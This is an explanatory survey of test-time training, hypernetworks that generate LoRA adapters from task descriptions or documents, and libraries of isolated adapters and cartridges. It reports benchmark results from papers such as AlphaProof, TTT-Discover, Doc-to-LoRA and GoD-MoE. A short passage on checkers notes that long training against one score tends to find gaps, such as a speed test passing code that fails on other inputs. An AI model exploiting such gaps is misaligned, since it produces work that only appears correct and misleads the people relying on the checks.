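In some fields, a program can check whether an answer is right even though nobody knows the answer in advance. For example, it can check a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, or measure how fast a piece of code runs. A wrong answer then earns no reward even if many attempts produce it, so it becomes reasonable to use a lot of computing on one problem.

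The best-known case is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes how it works. AlphaProof first trains on a large stock of formal problems. When it meets a problem it still can't solve, it generates a very large number of variants, tries to prove them, and trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. It then returns to the original problem.

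The variants are needed because a checker alone provides no usable training signal on a hard problem. If the prover has a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all score 0, and identical rewards give gradient descent no information about which attempts to reinforce. The prover might solve a simpler version of the problem, perhaps a special case, once in a hundred attempts, so a thousand attempts would give it about ten proofs to learn from. As the prover improves, it can prove harder variants, and eventually it may prove the original too.

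At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the one that the fewest contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and their combined score reached silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and the harder ones took up to three days of computing, far more time than contestants get.

TTT-Discover, from Yuksekgonul and colleagues' *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), applies test-time training to open problems and aims to beat the best known result. The model proposes a solution, a program scores it, and the model trains on the outcome and tries again, often starting from one of its better earlier attempts. The method needs a score that can rise gradually, such as a program's speed or the tightness of a mathematical bound.

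TTT-Discover uses a training objective that gives extra weight to the highest-scoring attempts, because discovery requires only one good solution. Reinforcement learning usually aims for a high average reward, which is the wrong goal for this purpose. For example, a model that always scores 0.80 has a much higher average than one with a 90% chance of scoring 0.50 and a 10% chance of scoring 0.95 on each attempt. But in 20 attempts, the second model has an 88% chance of scoring 0.95 at least once.

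Yuksekgonul and colleagues report new best results on nearly every problem they tried. These included an Erdős problem about how two sets of numbers overlap, a programming contest for graphics processors in which their code ran up to twice as fast as earlier entries, and a task that involved removing noise from single-cell data. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. That is very cheap for a faster program that will run on thousands of machines, or for a bound that mathematicians have worked on for years, though it would be far too expensive for a chatbot question.

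The checker has to measure what people want, though. Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original question. A speed test with a few sample inputs might pass code that fails on others, and a long training run against one score is likely to find such gaps. This is presumably why Yuksekgonul and colleagues had outside experts or the contest organisers review their solutions.

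### What happens to the specialist afterwards

The experiments used contest maths, grid puzzles and short factual questions, which are convenient to study because a program can mark the answers. None of the experiments included tasks like writing a legal letter or doing a week of office work, for which a training signal is much harder to define. The designers also knew beforehand what skill they wanted and chose a method to suit it. Lu and Kankanhalli make this point about AlphaProof and TTT-Discover, and note that an unsuitable method can make a system perform worse than the frozen model.

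Hou and colleagues distinguish learning from extra computation, such as sampling many answers, which can improve one reply but usually leaves the system unchanged. By that standard, much test-time training only partly counts as learning. Akyürek and colleagues change the weights temporarily for one puzzle, then return to the base model for the next. Little is lost on ARC, because the next puzzle has a different rule. TTT-Discover is designed to find one excellent solution, whether or not the trained model is useful for anything else.

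In other cases the trained weights might well be worth keeping. When Zuo and colleagues trained a model on one benchmark, it also improved on the others they tested. A SEAL adapter contains facts that someone may ask about later. The simplest way to keep such gains is to leave each update in place and train the next on top of it.

Zweiger and colleagues tried this with a stream of eight passages. The model wrote a self-edit for each passage, trained on it, and then answered questions on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually with more updates but did not collapse. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, so a system with some protection might forget less. Still, the forgetting was visible after only a few short passages.

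## Generating a specialist in a single pass

Training a specialist for each request takes about seven minutes for one ARC puzzle and up to three days for an olympiad problem. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, avoids that wait. In the systems below, a user types a task description or supplies a document, and the hypernetwork produces the matrices A and B of a LoRA adapter in one forward pass, meaning it runs once with no gradient steps. This usually takes less than a second.

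The catch is that someone has to train the hypernetwork first, on a large number of tasks. Write θ for the frozen base model's weights, φ for the hypernetwork's weights, z for a task's description and D for its examples. Training looks for

φ* = arg min over φ of E[ L(D; θ + H_φ(z)) ]

where E is the average over the training tasks and their descriptions. At each step the program picks a task, generates an adapter from its description, attaches the adapter to the base model and measures the loss on that task's examples. The gradient passes back through the base model and the adapter into φ, and only φ changes. Test-time training searches for one adapter's weights and starts again with each task. Here, one long search over φ has to serve every task, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

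Suppose a base model has a single weight, 2, and outputs 2x. Each task is to multiply x by some number k, and the task description is just k. The right adapter adds k − 2 to the weight. A hypernetwork of the form ak + b, trained on k = 3 and k = 5, learns a = 1 and b = −2. Given k = 4, it outputs 2, and the model then multiplies x by 4 without having trained on any examples of that task. No output of this hypernetwork can make the model compute x², because the adapter only changes the number that x is multiplied by.

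David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le described hypernetworks in 2016. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used a hypernetwork to produce adapters for a text model, after fine-tuning the text model on all the training tasks.

### From a task description

In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo (2025) trained a hypernetwork on 479 language tasks. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 descriptions of each task. A separate text model turns a description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The hypernetwork combines this list with a code for one layer and matrix type in the base model, and outputs A and B for that matrix. The adapter has 3.4 million numbers, and the largest of the paper's three hypernetworks has 55 million weights.

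They tested it with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, on ten benchmarks outside the training set. These are the averages for the eight on which the paper also gives an average for adapters trained in the ordinary way:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 60.0% |
| Task description in the prompt | 65.8% |
| Three solved examples in the prompt | 66.5% |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 71.9% |
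| Text-to-LoRA | 73.9% |
| A separate adapter trained on each benchmark | 75.8% |

The generated adapters clearly outperform the prompts. But the single shared adapter, which does not use the description, provides 12 of the 14 points gained over the base model. So most of the improvement seems to come from training on this general kind of question, and only about two points from having a specialist.

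The small average gap to ordinary training also somewhat overstates how well the generated adapters perform. On two benchmarks, PIQA and WinoGrande, the ordinary adapters did badly, probably because they fitted their training examples too closely, and the generated ones beat them by 12 and 13 points. On the other six, the ordinary adapters lead by almost 7 points on average. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, they score 92.6% and the generated ones 66.5%.

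Text-to-LoRA gained less with a stronger base model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. It averaged 76.9% over the ten benchmarks, against 75.9% for putting the description in the prompt. On HumanEval, a programming test, the generated adapter lowered the score from 66.5% to 64.6%, while the description in the prompt raised it to 68.3%. The training tasks included no code generation, so HumanEval may have been too unlike them. But the evidence is mixed, since Mistral's score on another programming test rose from 43.1% to 51.9%. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that resemble some of the training tasks, so the averages are weak evidence of how the method would do on unfamiliar work.

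A poor description can also produce a poor specialist. Charakorn and colleagues tested this on a version of the hypernetwork that had learned to reproduce nine existing adapters. The specialists it generated averaged 72% to 73% with suitable descriptions, 63.5% with random strings of characters, and 51.4% with descriptions of other tasks, which was below the base model's 55.8%.

Developers have already published hundreds of adapters, so a hypernetwork can be trained to copy them. This worked for storing those nine adapters compactly, but it did worse on new tasks, averaging 61.8% against 66.3% for training on the tasks themselves. This is probably because adapters for similar tasks don't have similar weights. Charakorn and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two kinds of similarity. Very different-looking adapters can do the same job. For instance, doubling every number in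 A and halving every number in B leaves the product BA unchanged. A hypernetwork trained to copy adapters has to learn these arbitrary differences, while one trained on task loss can learn any weights that work.

By the paper's estimate, generating an adapter takes about 0.03 trillion arithmetic operations, nearly all of them in the text model that encodes the description. By comparison, reading three solved examples in the prompt adds more than 3 trillion operations to each question.

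### From a document

A task description mostly tells the base model which of its abilities to use. A document contains facts the model has never seen, so the adapter has to store a lot more. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train their hypernetwork to make the model behave as though the document were still in its prompt:

min over φ of E[ KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ+H_φ(c)(y | x) ) ]

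Here c is the document, x is a question about it and y is an answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first set comes from the base model with the document in its prompt, and the second from the same model with the adapter and no document. A language model generates most of the questions and the base model answers them with the document in its prompt, so people don't have to write any answers.

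To make an adapter, the system runs the document through the base model and collects the numbers inside each layer. The hypernetwork, which has 309 million weights, condenses these into an adapter of rank 8. It divides a long document into chunks and makes an adapter for each. Stacking two of these gives

[B₁ B₂] [A₁ ; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

so the combined adapter has rank 16 and more room for facts.

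On the SQuAD reading questions, Gemma 2, a base model with 2 billion weights, reached 82.5% of its score with the passage in the prompt when it used the generated adapters instead. On a sample of 100 questions it reached 86.6%, and each adapter took about 0.09 seconds to generate. The ordinary alternative is to have a model write questions about the passage and then train a new adapter on them. With 100 questions per passage, that took more than ten minutes and reached only 65.0%. Charakorn and colleagues concede that ordinary training would probably beat the generated adapters if it used hundreds or thousands of questions. An adapter trained on the exact test question reached 98.8% in about nine seconds, but a real system wouldn't have the question in advance.

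The savings are larger for long documents. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, Doc-to-LoRA took 0.2 seconds and 11.5 gigabytes of extra memory to make an adapter, or 3.8 gigabytes when it made the adapter one layer at a time. The model with the adapter reached about 85% of the score it got with the document in its prompt. Ordinary training on 25 questions took almost eight minutes and 60 gigabytes, and reached 74.5%. While answering, the model needed about 1 gigabyte of extra memory with the document in its prompt and less than a tenth of that with an adapter. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, but Gemma 2 can process only about 8,000, so putting the document in the prompt is a weak baseline for the longest ones.

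Doc-to-LoRA may also have learned to treat every question as being about the document. That works for a reading test, but the adapter could distort the answer if it stays loaded when the user changes the subject.

*Generative Adapter* (2024), by Tong Chen and colleagues, was an earlier system of this kind. It reads a stream of text in chunks and, after each chunk, produces a new adapter from everything read so far. This takes only forward passes, and the adapter stays the same size no matter how much text arrives. Its hypernetwork learns to predict the actual words of texts and reference answers, while Doc-to-LoRA learns to match the base model's own answers.

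The two systems are hard to compare because the usual score, F1, rewards short answers. F1 combines precision (how much of the answer matches the reference) with recall (how much of the reference appears in the answer). If the reference is "1931", the answer "The bridge opened in 1931" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/5, so its F1 is 0.33. A model that answers with only a year and is right half the time averages 0.5. Charakorn and colleagues found this pattern when they tested Generative Adapter. Its F1 was well above the base model's, but its recall was much lower. Generative Adapter competes with their own system, but their objection is sound. An F1 gain after a change in answering style is weak evidence that a model has absorbed a document.

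Researchers have started to apply the same method to the written instructions that AI agents use. *Parametric Skills* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that turns a skill description into an adapter. In the first stage of training, the model has to reconstruct the skill's text. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to update an agent repeatedly in response to a supervisor's comments. With both methods, people can store and correct the text and then regenerate the adapter, which is much easier than finding a mistake in millions of numbers.

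### Exact facts and long documents

The largest test so far used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model with 284 billion weights. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork to produce adapters that let the model recite a document word for word when its prompt contained only the instruction "Reproduce the document."

On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with an adapter and 63.4% without one. The score without an adapter is high because much of any text is easy to guess. The adapter reduced the number of errors by about 59%.

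This accuracy is impressive for a single pass but too low to rely on for exact facts. The test gave the model the true text up to each token, so a mistake could not affect later predictions. If each token had an independent 84.9% chance of being right, a run of ten would be entirely correct only about 19% of the time. Names and numbers are often harder to predict than the average token, and one wrong digit makes an account number in a contract useless. Devine and colleagues knew of this problem and gave extra weight in training to tokens the model still got wrong.

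Length causes a more abrupt failure. These are the results for one set of 32 documents, cut to different lengths:

| Tokens in document | With adapter | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.1% | 67.8% |
| 1,024 | 87.3% | 65.7% |
| 4,096 | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| 8,192 | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| 16,384 | 25.4% | 67.6% |

The hypernetwork was trained on documents of at most 4,096 tokens, or eight chunks. The adapter was barely useful for documents twice that length, and much worse than using no adapter for documents four times that length.

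Interference between adapters is a plausible reason for the Internalizer's collapse, though neither paper tests this directly. Stacked adapters add together, so each one affects the model's output even when the question concerns another chunk. This may also explain an apparently contradictory result from Doc-to-LoRA. Charakorn and colleagues trained a version of their system to remember a four-digit number hidden in up to 256 tokens of irrelevant text, and it still found the number almost every time in 40,000 tokens. That document contained only one fact worth storing, whereas every chunk of a real document has content. The Internalizer also did worse on novels than on text extracted from PDF files, which it had trained on.

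Devine and colleagues measured only recitation. They didn't test whether the model could answer questions using an adapter, or compare the adapters with ordinary LoRA training or with putting the document in the prompt. They expect the most practical use to be keeping the document in the prompt and adding the adapter for extra accuracy, but they leave that for later work. Doc-to-LoRA offers some early support for this approach. On two sets of long documents, the adapter and document together gave slightly better answers than the document alone, though short passages showed no such gain.

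### Moving to a new base model

An adapter normally works with only one base model, because its matrices have to match that model's dimensions and its values depend on that model's internal representations. A hypernetwork that produces such adapters has the same limitation, so a company that switches to a better base model may have to pay for the long training phase again.

Geist (2026), in *PorTAL*, gives a partial answer. PorTAL represents each task as a list of 256 numbers that doesn't depend on the base model. A large shared network turns this list into standard-sized matrices Â and B̂, and two thin matrices for each type of adapted weight matrix then fit them to a particular model:

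A = Â P_in,  B = P_out B̂

To move to a new base model, PorTAL freezes the task lists and the shared network and trains little more than P_in and P_out.

Geist trained PorTAL on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then moved it to the 8-billion version. Accuracy over 14 tasks was 66.7% for the unadapted model, 79.2% with PorTAL and 79.5% with a new LoRA adapter trained for each task, so PorTAL recovered about 98% of the gain from training new adapters. On Gemma 3, a model from another company, it recovered about 94%. Converting a finished adapter directly to the 8-billion model recovered only 14%. PorTAL needed about 500 examples per task to match new adapters trained on about 1,000. In a later test with one training run, reported on the model page *portal gemma 4 e2b*, PorTAL scored 73.6% and ordinary adapters scored 70.8%.

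These results are good, but all 14 tasks are multiple-choice, which is an easy kind of test. The average also includes some weak results, such as OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where PorTAL recovered only about 42% of the gain. PorTAL learns each task's 256 numbers from examples rather than from a description or document, so a new task still needs a training run. Geist suggests computing the numbers from a description, as in Text-to-LoRA, but leaves that for future work.

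The Internalizer combines document input with a similar division into shared and model-specific parts. Devine and colleagues first trained the shared part on five small models of 1 to 3 billion weights, then moved it to DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a trial with 64-token documents, the transferred hypernetworks passed 90% accuracy, while one trained from scratch for the same number of steps stayed below 75%. So the shared part carries over to a model roughly a hundred times larger. But the full move took 64 H200 processors about three days, or some 4,600 processor-hours, which is a lot for a company that changes its base model every few months.

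### Training from a generated adapter

The hypernetwork can also produce a first version of the adapter, which a few steps of gradient descent on the actual task can then correct.

In the one-weight example, suppose the hypernetwork's adapter for k = 4 is slightly off and the model multiplies by 3.9. With squared error as the loss, an input of 1 and a step size of 0.25, each gradient step halves the error. Bringing the error below 0.01 takes four steps from 3.9, compared with eight from the base model's weight of 2. The gradient steps can also correct mistakes that the hypernetwork would make every time.

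*Microfitting* (Ryan, Devine and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Internalizer's adapters and reports that one pass through the training questions is enough, whereas a fresh adapter needs more. The gradient steps update a temporary copy of the hypernetwork, which then generates the final adapters. This training brings back the main difficulty of test-time training, because the system again needs questions with trustworthy answers.

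## Keeping specialists and memories in a growing library

A system that trains each update on top of the last gradually loses what it learned earlier, as SEAL did after only eight passages. A simple way to prevent this is parameter isolation, which gives each task its own weights and freezes them once training on that task ends.

The system handles task j with weights θ₀ + Δⱼ, where θ₀ is the frozen base model's weights and Δⱼ is the weights added for that task. Training on a later task k changes only Δₖ, which isn't in that sum, so the output on task j stays exactly the same, however different the tasks are. Methods that keep all the knowledge in one set of weights can't guarantee this. They usually penalise changes to weights that seem important for old tasks, which reduces forgetting but doesn't rule it out.

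To keep this guarantee, the system has to store a growing number of parts and pick the right one for each request. Learning one task also no longer automatically improves the others, as it sometimes does when tasks share weights, so the designer has to provide another way for tasks to use what they have in common.

### Columns, masks and reusable functions

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task a whole new network, which they called a column. They worked at Google DeepMind and trained programs to play video games. When a program moved on to a second game, they froze the first column and started another with random weights. Each layer of the new column reads the layer below it in its own column and in every older one:

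hᵢ(k) = f( Wᵢ(k) hᵢ₋₁(k) + Σ Uᵢ(k, j) hᵢ₋₁(j) ), summed over the older columns j < k

Here hᵢ(k) is the output of layer i in column k, W holds the column's own weights, U holds the connections from older columns, and f sets negative numbers to zero. If the first column learned to find the ball in Pong, a column for a variant of Pong can use that ball detector through U. If the old features don't help, training can leave U close to zero. No connections run from new columns to old ones, so learning a new game doesn't worsen performance on the old ones.

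Rusu and colleagues measured a program's score over the whole of training as a percentage of a fresh network's score on the same game. On altered versions of Pong, two columns averaged 209%, compared with 181% for ordinary fine-tuning of one network. But a second column beside a frozen column of random weights, which contained no knowledge, also reached 134%, so some of the benefit came from extra size. On a set of unrelated Atari games, two columns did no better than fine-tuning (132% and 133%), though they preserve what the network learned on the old game, which fine-tuning overwrites.

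The drawback is that every task adds another network. Rusu and colleagues found that the new columns used only a fraction of their capacity, and that this fraction shrank as the number of columns grew. They suggested pruning as a remedy. Someone also had to specify which game the program was playing so that it could use the right column.

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) uses pruning to fit several tasks into one network of fixed size. After training on a task, it sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, typically 75% of them, and briefly retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy. It then freezes the retrained weights and trains the zeroed ones on the next task, which also uses the frozen weights. The system records which task first used each weight, and when it runs an old task, it switches off every weight first used by a later task.

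"PackNet: Adding Multiple Tasks to a Single Network by Iterative Pruning" started with an image network trained on ImageNet and added tasks for identifying birds, cars and flowers. The combined network's error rates were 25.0% on birds, 15.8% on cars and 9.8% on flowers, compared with 22.6%, 14.0% and 8.7% for separate networks. It took up 595 megabytes, while four separate networks took up 2,173. The first round of pruning raised the ImageNet error from 28.4% to 30.9%, and adding more tasks did not change it further. Another method, which kept all the weights trainable, ended with an ImageNet error of 39.2%.

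PackNet eventually runs out of free weights. If each task keeps a quarter of the weights still free, the second task starts with 75% of the network free, the fifth with 32% and the tenth with under 8%. The tenth task would keep about 2% of the network's weights. The network can also use the weights from earlier tasks, so this may be enough when the tasks are similar, but it could do badly on an unusual task that arrives late.

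*HOUDINI* (Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2018) describes a system much closer to the library that Chollet proposes. It stores small neural functions, such as one that recognises a digit in a picture. For each new task, a search algorithm tries programs that combine functions from the library with new, untrained ones. Gradient descent trains the untrained parts of each program, and the system keeps the program with the lowest error on held-out examples. It then freezes that program's functions and adds them to the library.

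In one test, the system learned to recognise two different digits and then had to count how often the first one appeared in a list of pictures. The search found a program that applied the old recogniser for that digit to every picture and passed the results to a new counting function. In another test, the system learned to count digits and then had to count toys. It reused the counting function, which had never been trained on toys, and trained a new function to recognise them. Old knowledge can sometimes make a new task harder, but the library always contains untrained versions of its functions that the search can use instead.

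The search is feasible because every function has a type that states what kind of data it takes and returns. A function that outputs a single number can't feed one that expects a picture, so the search skips that combination without training it. In one sequence, the fourth task had about 6.5 million possible six-part programs without types and 175 with them. The count with types was 44 for the first task and roughly quadrupled as the library grew. Valkov and colleagues tested sequences of at most nine tasks, and a library of thousands of functions would need a much better way to narrow the search.

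Reusing a finished function wasn't always best, either. On a test of finding the shortest route across a grid of digit pictures, HOUDINI's typical error was 1.50, compared with 6.49 for a network trained from scratch. But when the pictures changed to speed-limit signs, HOUDINI kept its route-finding function and its error was 3.31, while a simpler method that copied the previous network's weights and continued training had an error of 2.08.

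### Adding a part only when the old ones fall short

A library grows more slowly if the system first checks whether it already has what a new task needs. *Grow-on-Demand* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes GoD-MoE, a system that does this in a language model. It puts several small LoRA adapters, called experts, in each attention layer (the part of the network that combines information from different tokens). A small gate picks two experts for each input. After each task, the system freezes the experts that the task used most.

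When a new task arrives, the system runs 1% of the task's training data through the model (50 examples in the experiments) and records how often the gate picks each expert. The system adds no experts if the gate mostly picks frozen ones, one if it picks a mixture of frozen and unfrozen ones, and two if it mostly picks unfrozen ones.

The system decides between these cases by comparing the gate's choices with three fixed patterns. Suppose the gate gives 50% and 10% of its weight to two frozen experts, and 30% and 10% to two unfrozen ones. The "frozen" pattern counts the top two frozen experts and scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The "mixed" pattern counts the top one of each kind and scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The "unfrozen" pattern counts the top two unfrozen experts and scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The mixed pattern scores highest, so the system adds one expert. GoD-MoE repeats the measurement with random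 parts of the network switched off and lowers the score of any pattern whose results vary a lot.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model from 2023, on eight tasks in a row, including science questions, code completion and meeting summaries. Their system's final average score was 55.7, compared with 23.1 for one ordinary LoRA adapter trained on each task in turn and 58.4 for training on all eight tasks at once, which avoids forgetting. The system had seven experts after four tasks, added none for the next three, and added two for the last task, which was in German.

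A version that always added an expert scored 56.1, so checking first lowered the score by 0.4 points and left the final model with 35% fewer trainable weights. This is a good tradeoff. But the check measures which experts the gate selects, not how well they do the new task. A gate could route an unfamiliar task with high confidence to old experts that are bad at it. That doesn't seem to have happened often with these eight tasks.

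GoD-MoE also doesn't fully isolate old tasks from new ones. Its scores on old tasks fell by 3.6 points on average, probably because it freezes only the most-used experts, so later tasks can still change the others.

CHEEM, a related system, makes this kind of decision for the layers of an image-recognition network. For each task, it can reuse, modify or skip a layer, or add a new one, according to NC State's *Researchers Improve AI’s Ability to Learn New Tasks Without Sacrificing Performance*. The article also reports that CHEEM came close to the accuracy of a model trained for one task alone. The researchers haven't yet tested it on models with billions of weights and are looking for partners with enough computing power.

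### An adapter for every document

Companies often ask a model many questions about the same documents, so a document is a natural unit for a library. Microfitting, Ryan and colleagues' method of generating an adapter and then training it briefly, stores one adapter per document. All five researchers work at Interval, which developed the method, and no independent group contributed to the results below.

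The frozen base model is DeepSeek V4 Flash, as in the Internalizer experiments. For each document, the system writes forty questions and answers them, using code where possible. It trains on ten documents together, with eight questions per gradient step, so one pass through the 400 questions takes 50 steps. It then saves a rank-16 LoRA adapter with 12.7 million weights for each document. When someone asks about a document, the system loads that document's adapter and also puts the document in the prompt.

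The adapter helps the model use the text. It doesn't have to memorise the text, because the model can still read it. One test question was how much more a British visa application would cost if a job weren't on a certain list. Answering it requires finding two fees in a table and subtracting. The base model answered £115. With the adapter, it gave the right answer, £591.

The system also revises its recipe for writing practice questions, which consists of a prompt and a set of constraints. After each batch of documents, it checks which errors the adapters corrected, which new errors they caused, and how the practice questions differed from the kind users ask. For example, the practice questions might involve shorter lists or state more clearly what to count. It then proposes a new recipe. In the full design, it adopts the new recipe only if adapters trained with it outperform adapters trained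 with the old one on the same new documents and questions.

These are the results of three rounds, each with ten new documents and 200 questions:

| Round | Base model | With adapters | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 63.5% | 15.0 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 48.0% | 66.0% | 18.0 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 51.0% | 70.5% | 19.5 | 38.2% |

The gain over the base model is large in every round, but the evidence that the recipe improved is much weaker. With 200 questions, chance could easily move each gain by three to five points, so it might explain the rise from 15.0 to 19.5. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that three samples can't establish what each revision contributed. They also report that a revised recipe beat the previous one on the same new documents, which is a better test, but they give no figures.

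Ryan and colleagues ran the experiment without real users. They had no large record of user questions, so they simulated one with a question generator based on examples from experts. The training recipe used examples of these simulated questions, but not the test questions themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the answers, and the lead author spot-checked some of them. The type of question stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the system would adapt if users started asking for something else.

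A further test varied the number of practice questions. The base model scored 59.8%. The score rose to 63.2% with 12 questions per document, 69.6% with 24 and 73.5% with 40. It was 72.5% with about 85, which took twice as long as 40. Ryan and colleagues didn't test anything between 40 and 85, so they don't claim that 40 is best. In a separate study with questions from the same recipe, the model with adapters also scored 73.5%, but the base model scored 66.9%. That would roughly halve the gain, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

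The adapters help most with questions about a few items. When a question involved one to three items, accuracy rose from 42% to 80%. With eleven to fifteen items, it rose only from 32% to 42%, and the model with the adapter got 40% of the questions wrong that the base model had answered correctly. On 48 questions that required a count, sum or filter over a whole table, accuracy was close to zero with or without an adapter. Ryan and colleagues think the adapter stores local relationships, such as which fee belongs to which visa, but doesn't improve the model's ability to do long calculations.

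The experiments used the model with its thinking mode off, so it didn't write out intermediate steps before answering. A typical answer was three tokens long with thinking off and 378 with it on. Thinking is the obvious alternative to microfitting for questions that involve subtraction and ranking, and it needs no adapters, but the paper doesn't report the base model's accuracy with thinking on, so the two can't be compared. Microfitting would still be useful if it gave similar accuracy with a hundredth of the output.

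It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on having a separate adapter for each document. In an earlier experiment, average accuracy on two documents was 69.7% when the system trained on each alone and 83.5% when it trained on them as part of a group of ten. Training on the group involved more steps, but the adapters probably also benefited from practice on other documents. Ryan and colleagues attribute some of the gains to this broader learning, based on control experiments, and leave measuring it to future work. Text-to-LoRA's results also suggested a benefit from broader learning.

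All the test documents were short, at 2,200 to 4,000 tokens. A library of adapters for such documents improves the model's answers but doesn't save space in the prompt.

### Replacing the document

Other methods store enough of a document that the model no longer has to read it. Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025), in *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, also train a rank-16 LoRA adapter for each document, which they call a knowledge module. As in Doc-to-LoRA, the model with the module learns to imitate the model with the document in its prompt, but here gradient descent fits each module separately. The loss has two parts:

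KL( p(y | document) ‖ p(y | module) ) + Σ ‖hₗ(document) − hₗ(module)‖₁ / Zₗ

The KL term works as it does in Doc-to-LoRA. Here, y is either a summary of the document or a question and its answer. The sum compares the numbers inside each layer l, which gives every layer of the module a direct target. Scaling by Zₗ keeps any one layer from dominating the sum.

A module stores knowledge, but the model may not be good at using that knowledge for a particular kind of task. Caccia and colleagues therefore train one more adapter, the knowledge extractor, on question-answer pairs about many documents. The extractor learns to answer from modules in general, and also works with modules for documents it never saw in training.

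The tests used the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and two question-answering datasets, QuALITY and NarrativeQA. QuALITY has four-way multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 tokens. NarrativeQA has questions about much longer texts, and answers are scored by how closely they overlap with a reference answer.

| What the model has | QuALITY | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.8% | 12.5 |
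| Module trained to predict the document's text | 27.0% | 17.9 |
| Module trained by imitation | 39.0% | 27.3 |
| Extractor | 39.3% | 20.9 |
| Imitation module and extractor | 59.1% | 33.8 |
| Full document in the prompt | 46.0% | 38.0 |
| Retrieved passages and extractor | 62.2% | 36.7 |
| Retrieved passages, module and extractor | 66.3% | 40.8 |

On QuALITY, the module and the extractor each add about 11 points alone and 31 together, so the specialist's knowledge helps much more when the model also has a shared skill for using it. The 59.1% is not fairly comparable with the 46.0% for reading the document, because the extractor had practised on questions of the same kind. Retrieval, which uses a search tool to find relevant passages and add them to the prompt, scores higher than the module when both have an extractor. Combining the module, the extractor and retrieval gives the best results.

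Modules help much less when the model can already see the whole document. In a test on patients' medical records, the model scored 79.0% when it read the full record. Adding the module lowered the score to 75.3%, while adding both the module and an extractor raised it to 80.3%. The extractor alone gave 79.3%, so combining the module with it added one point, or four questions out of 400. Caccia and colleagues hadn't trained the modules with long texts in the prompt, which may be why adding the module alone lowered the score. Microfitting trains with the document in the prompt from the start, and its larger gains suggest that this helps, although the questions were very different.

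Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, store a different kind of memory. As a language model reads a prompt, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key works a bit like a label and the value like the content under that label. When the model processes a later token i, it computes a query qᵢ, compares this with all the keys, and takes an average of the values, weighted towards the best matches:

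yᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of a key. The model saves the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, so a company report of 100,000 tokens needs about 13 gigabytes for as long as a user is asking about it.

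A cartridge is a much smaller cache that the system makes by training. Eyuboglu and colleagues start with the keys and values of, for example, the first 2,048 tokens of a document. They keep the model's weights frozen and adjust the keys and values by gradient descent until the model behaves as if it had read the whole document. Their training method, called self-study, has the model hold conversations with itself about short chunks of the document. It then trains the cartridge to reproduce the word probabilities of a model that has the chunk in its context. When they instead trained cartridges on the more obvious task of predicting the document's text, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but was bad at answering other questions about it.

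On average across the tests, cartridges matched the quality of reading the document while using 38.6 times less memory, which let one processor generate text 26.4 times faster when serving many users. They also work for texts longer than the model can read at once. Llama 8B can process 128,000 tokens, but self-study turned a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, into a usable cartridge. With it, the model translated about as well as it did with a 60,000-token version that people had cut down to the relevant parts.

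Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters in the same way. As they made the adapters larger, the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test unrelated to the documents, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of similar sizes, it fell only to 54.3%. Adapters probably lowered the score more because they change the calculation for every token, while the entries in a cartridge have little effect when a query doesn't match their keys.

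The same property may explain why separately trained cartridges can work together. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined a cartridge for AMD's annual report to one for Pepsi's, with no further training, and asked questions that needed both reports. The pair predicted the correct answers better than either cartridge alone. It also did better than putting the reports in the prompt, though they had to be shortened to fit. They tried only pairs, so it is unknown whether twenty cartridges would work as well.

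Training a cartridge for Llama 8B takes about half an hour on eight H100 processors, so it only makes sense for a document that people will consult many times.

### Storage

Storage turns out to be the easiest of the problems that isolation creates, at least for small adapters. A microfitting adapter has 12.7 million weights. At two bytes each, that is 25.4 megabytes, so a library for 10,000 documents needs

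10,000 × 25.4 MB = 254 GB

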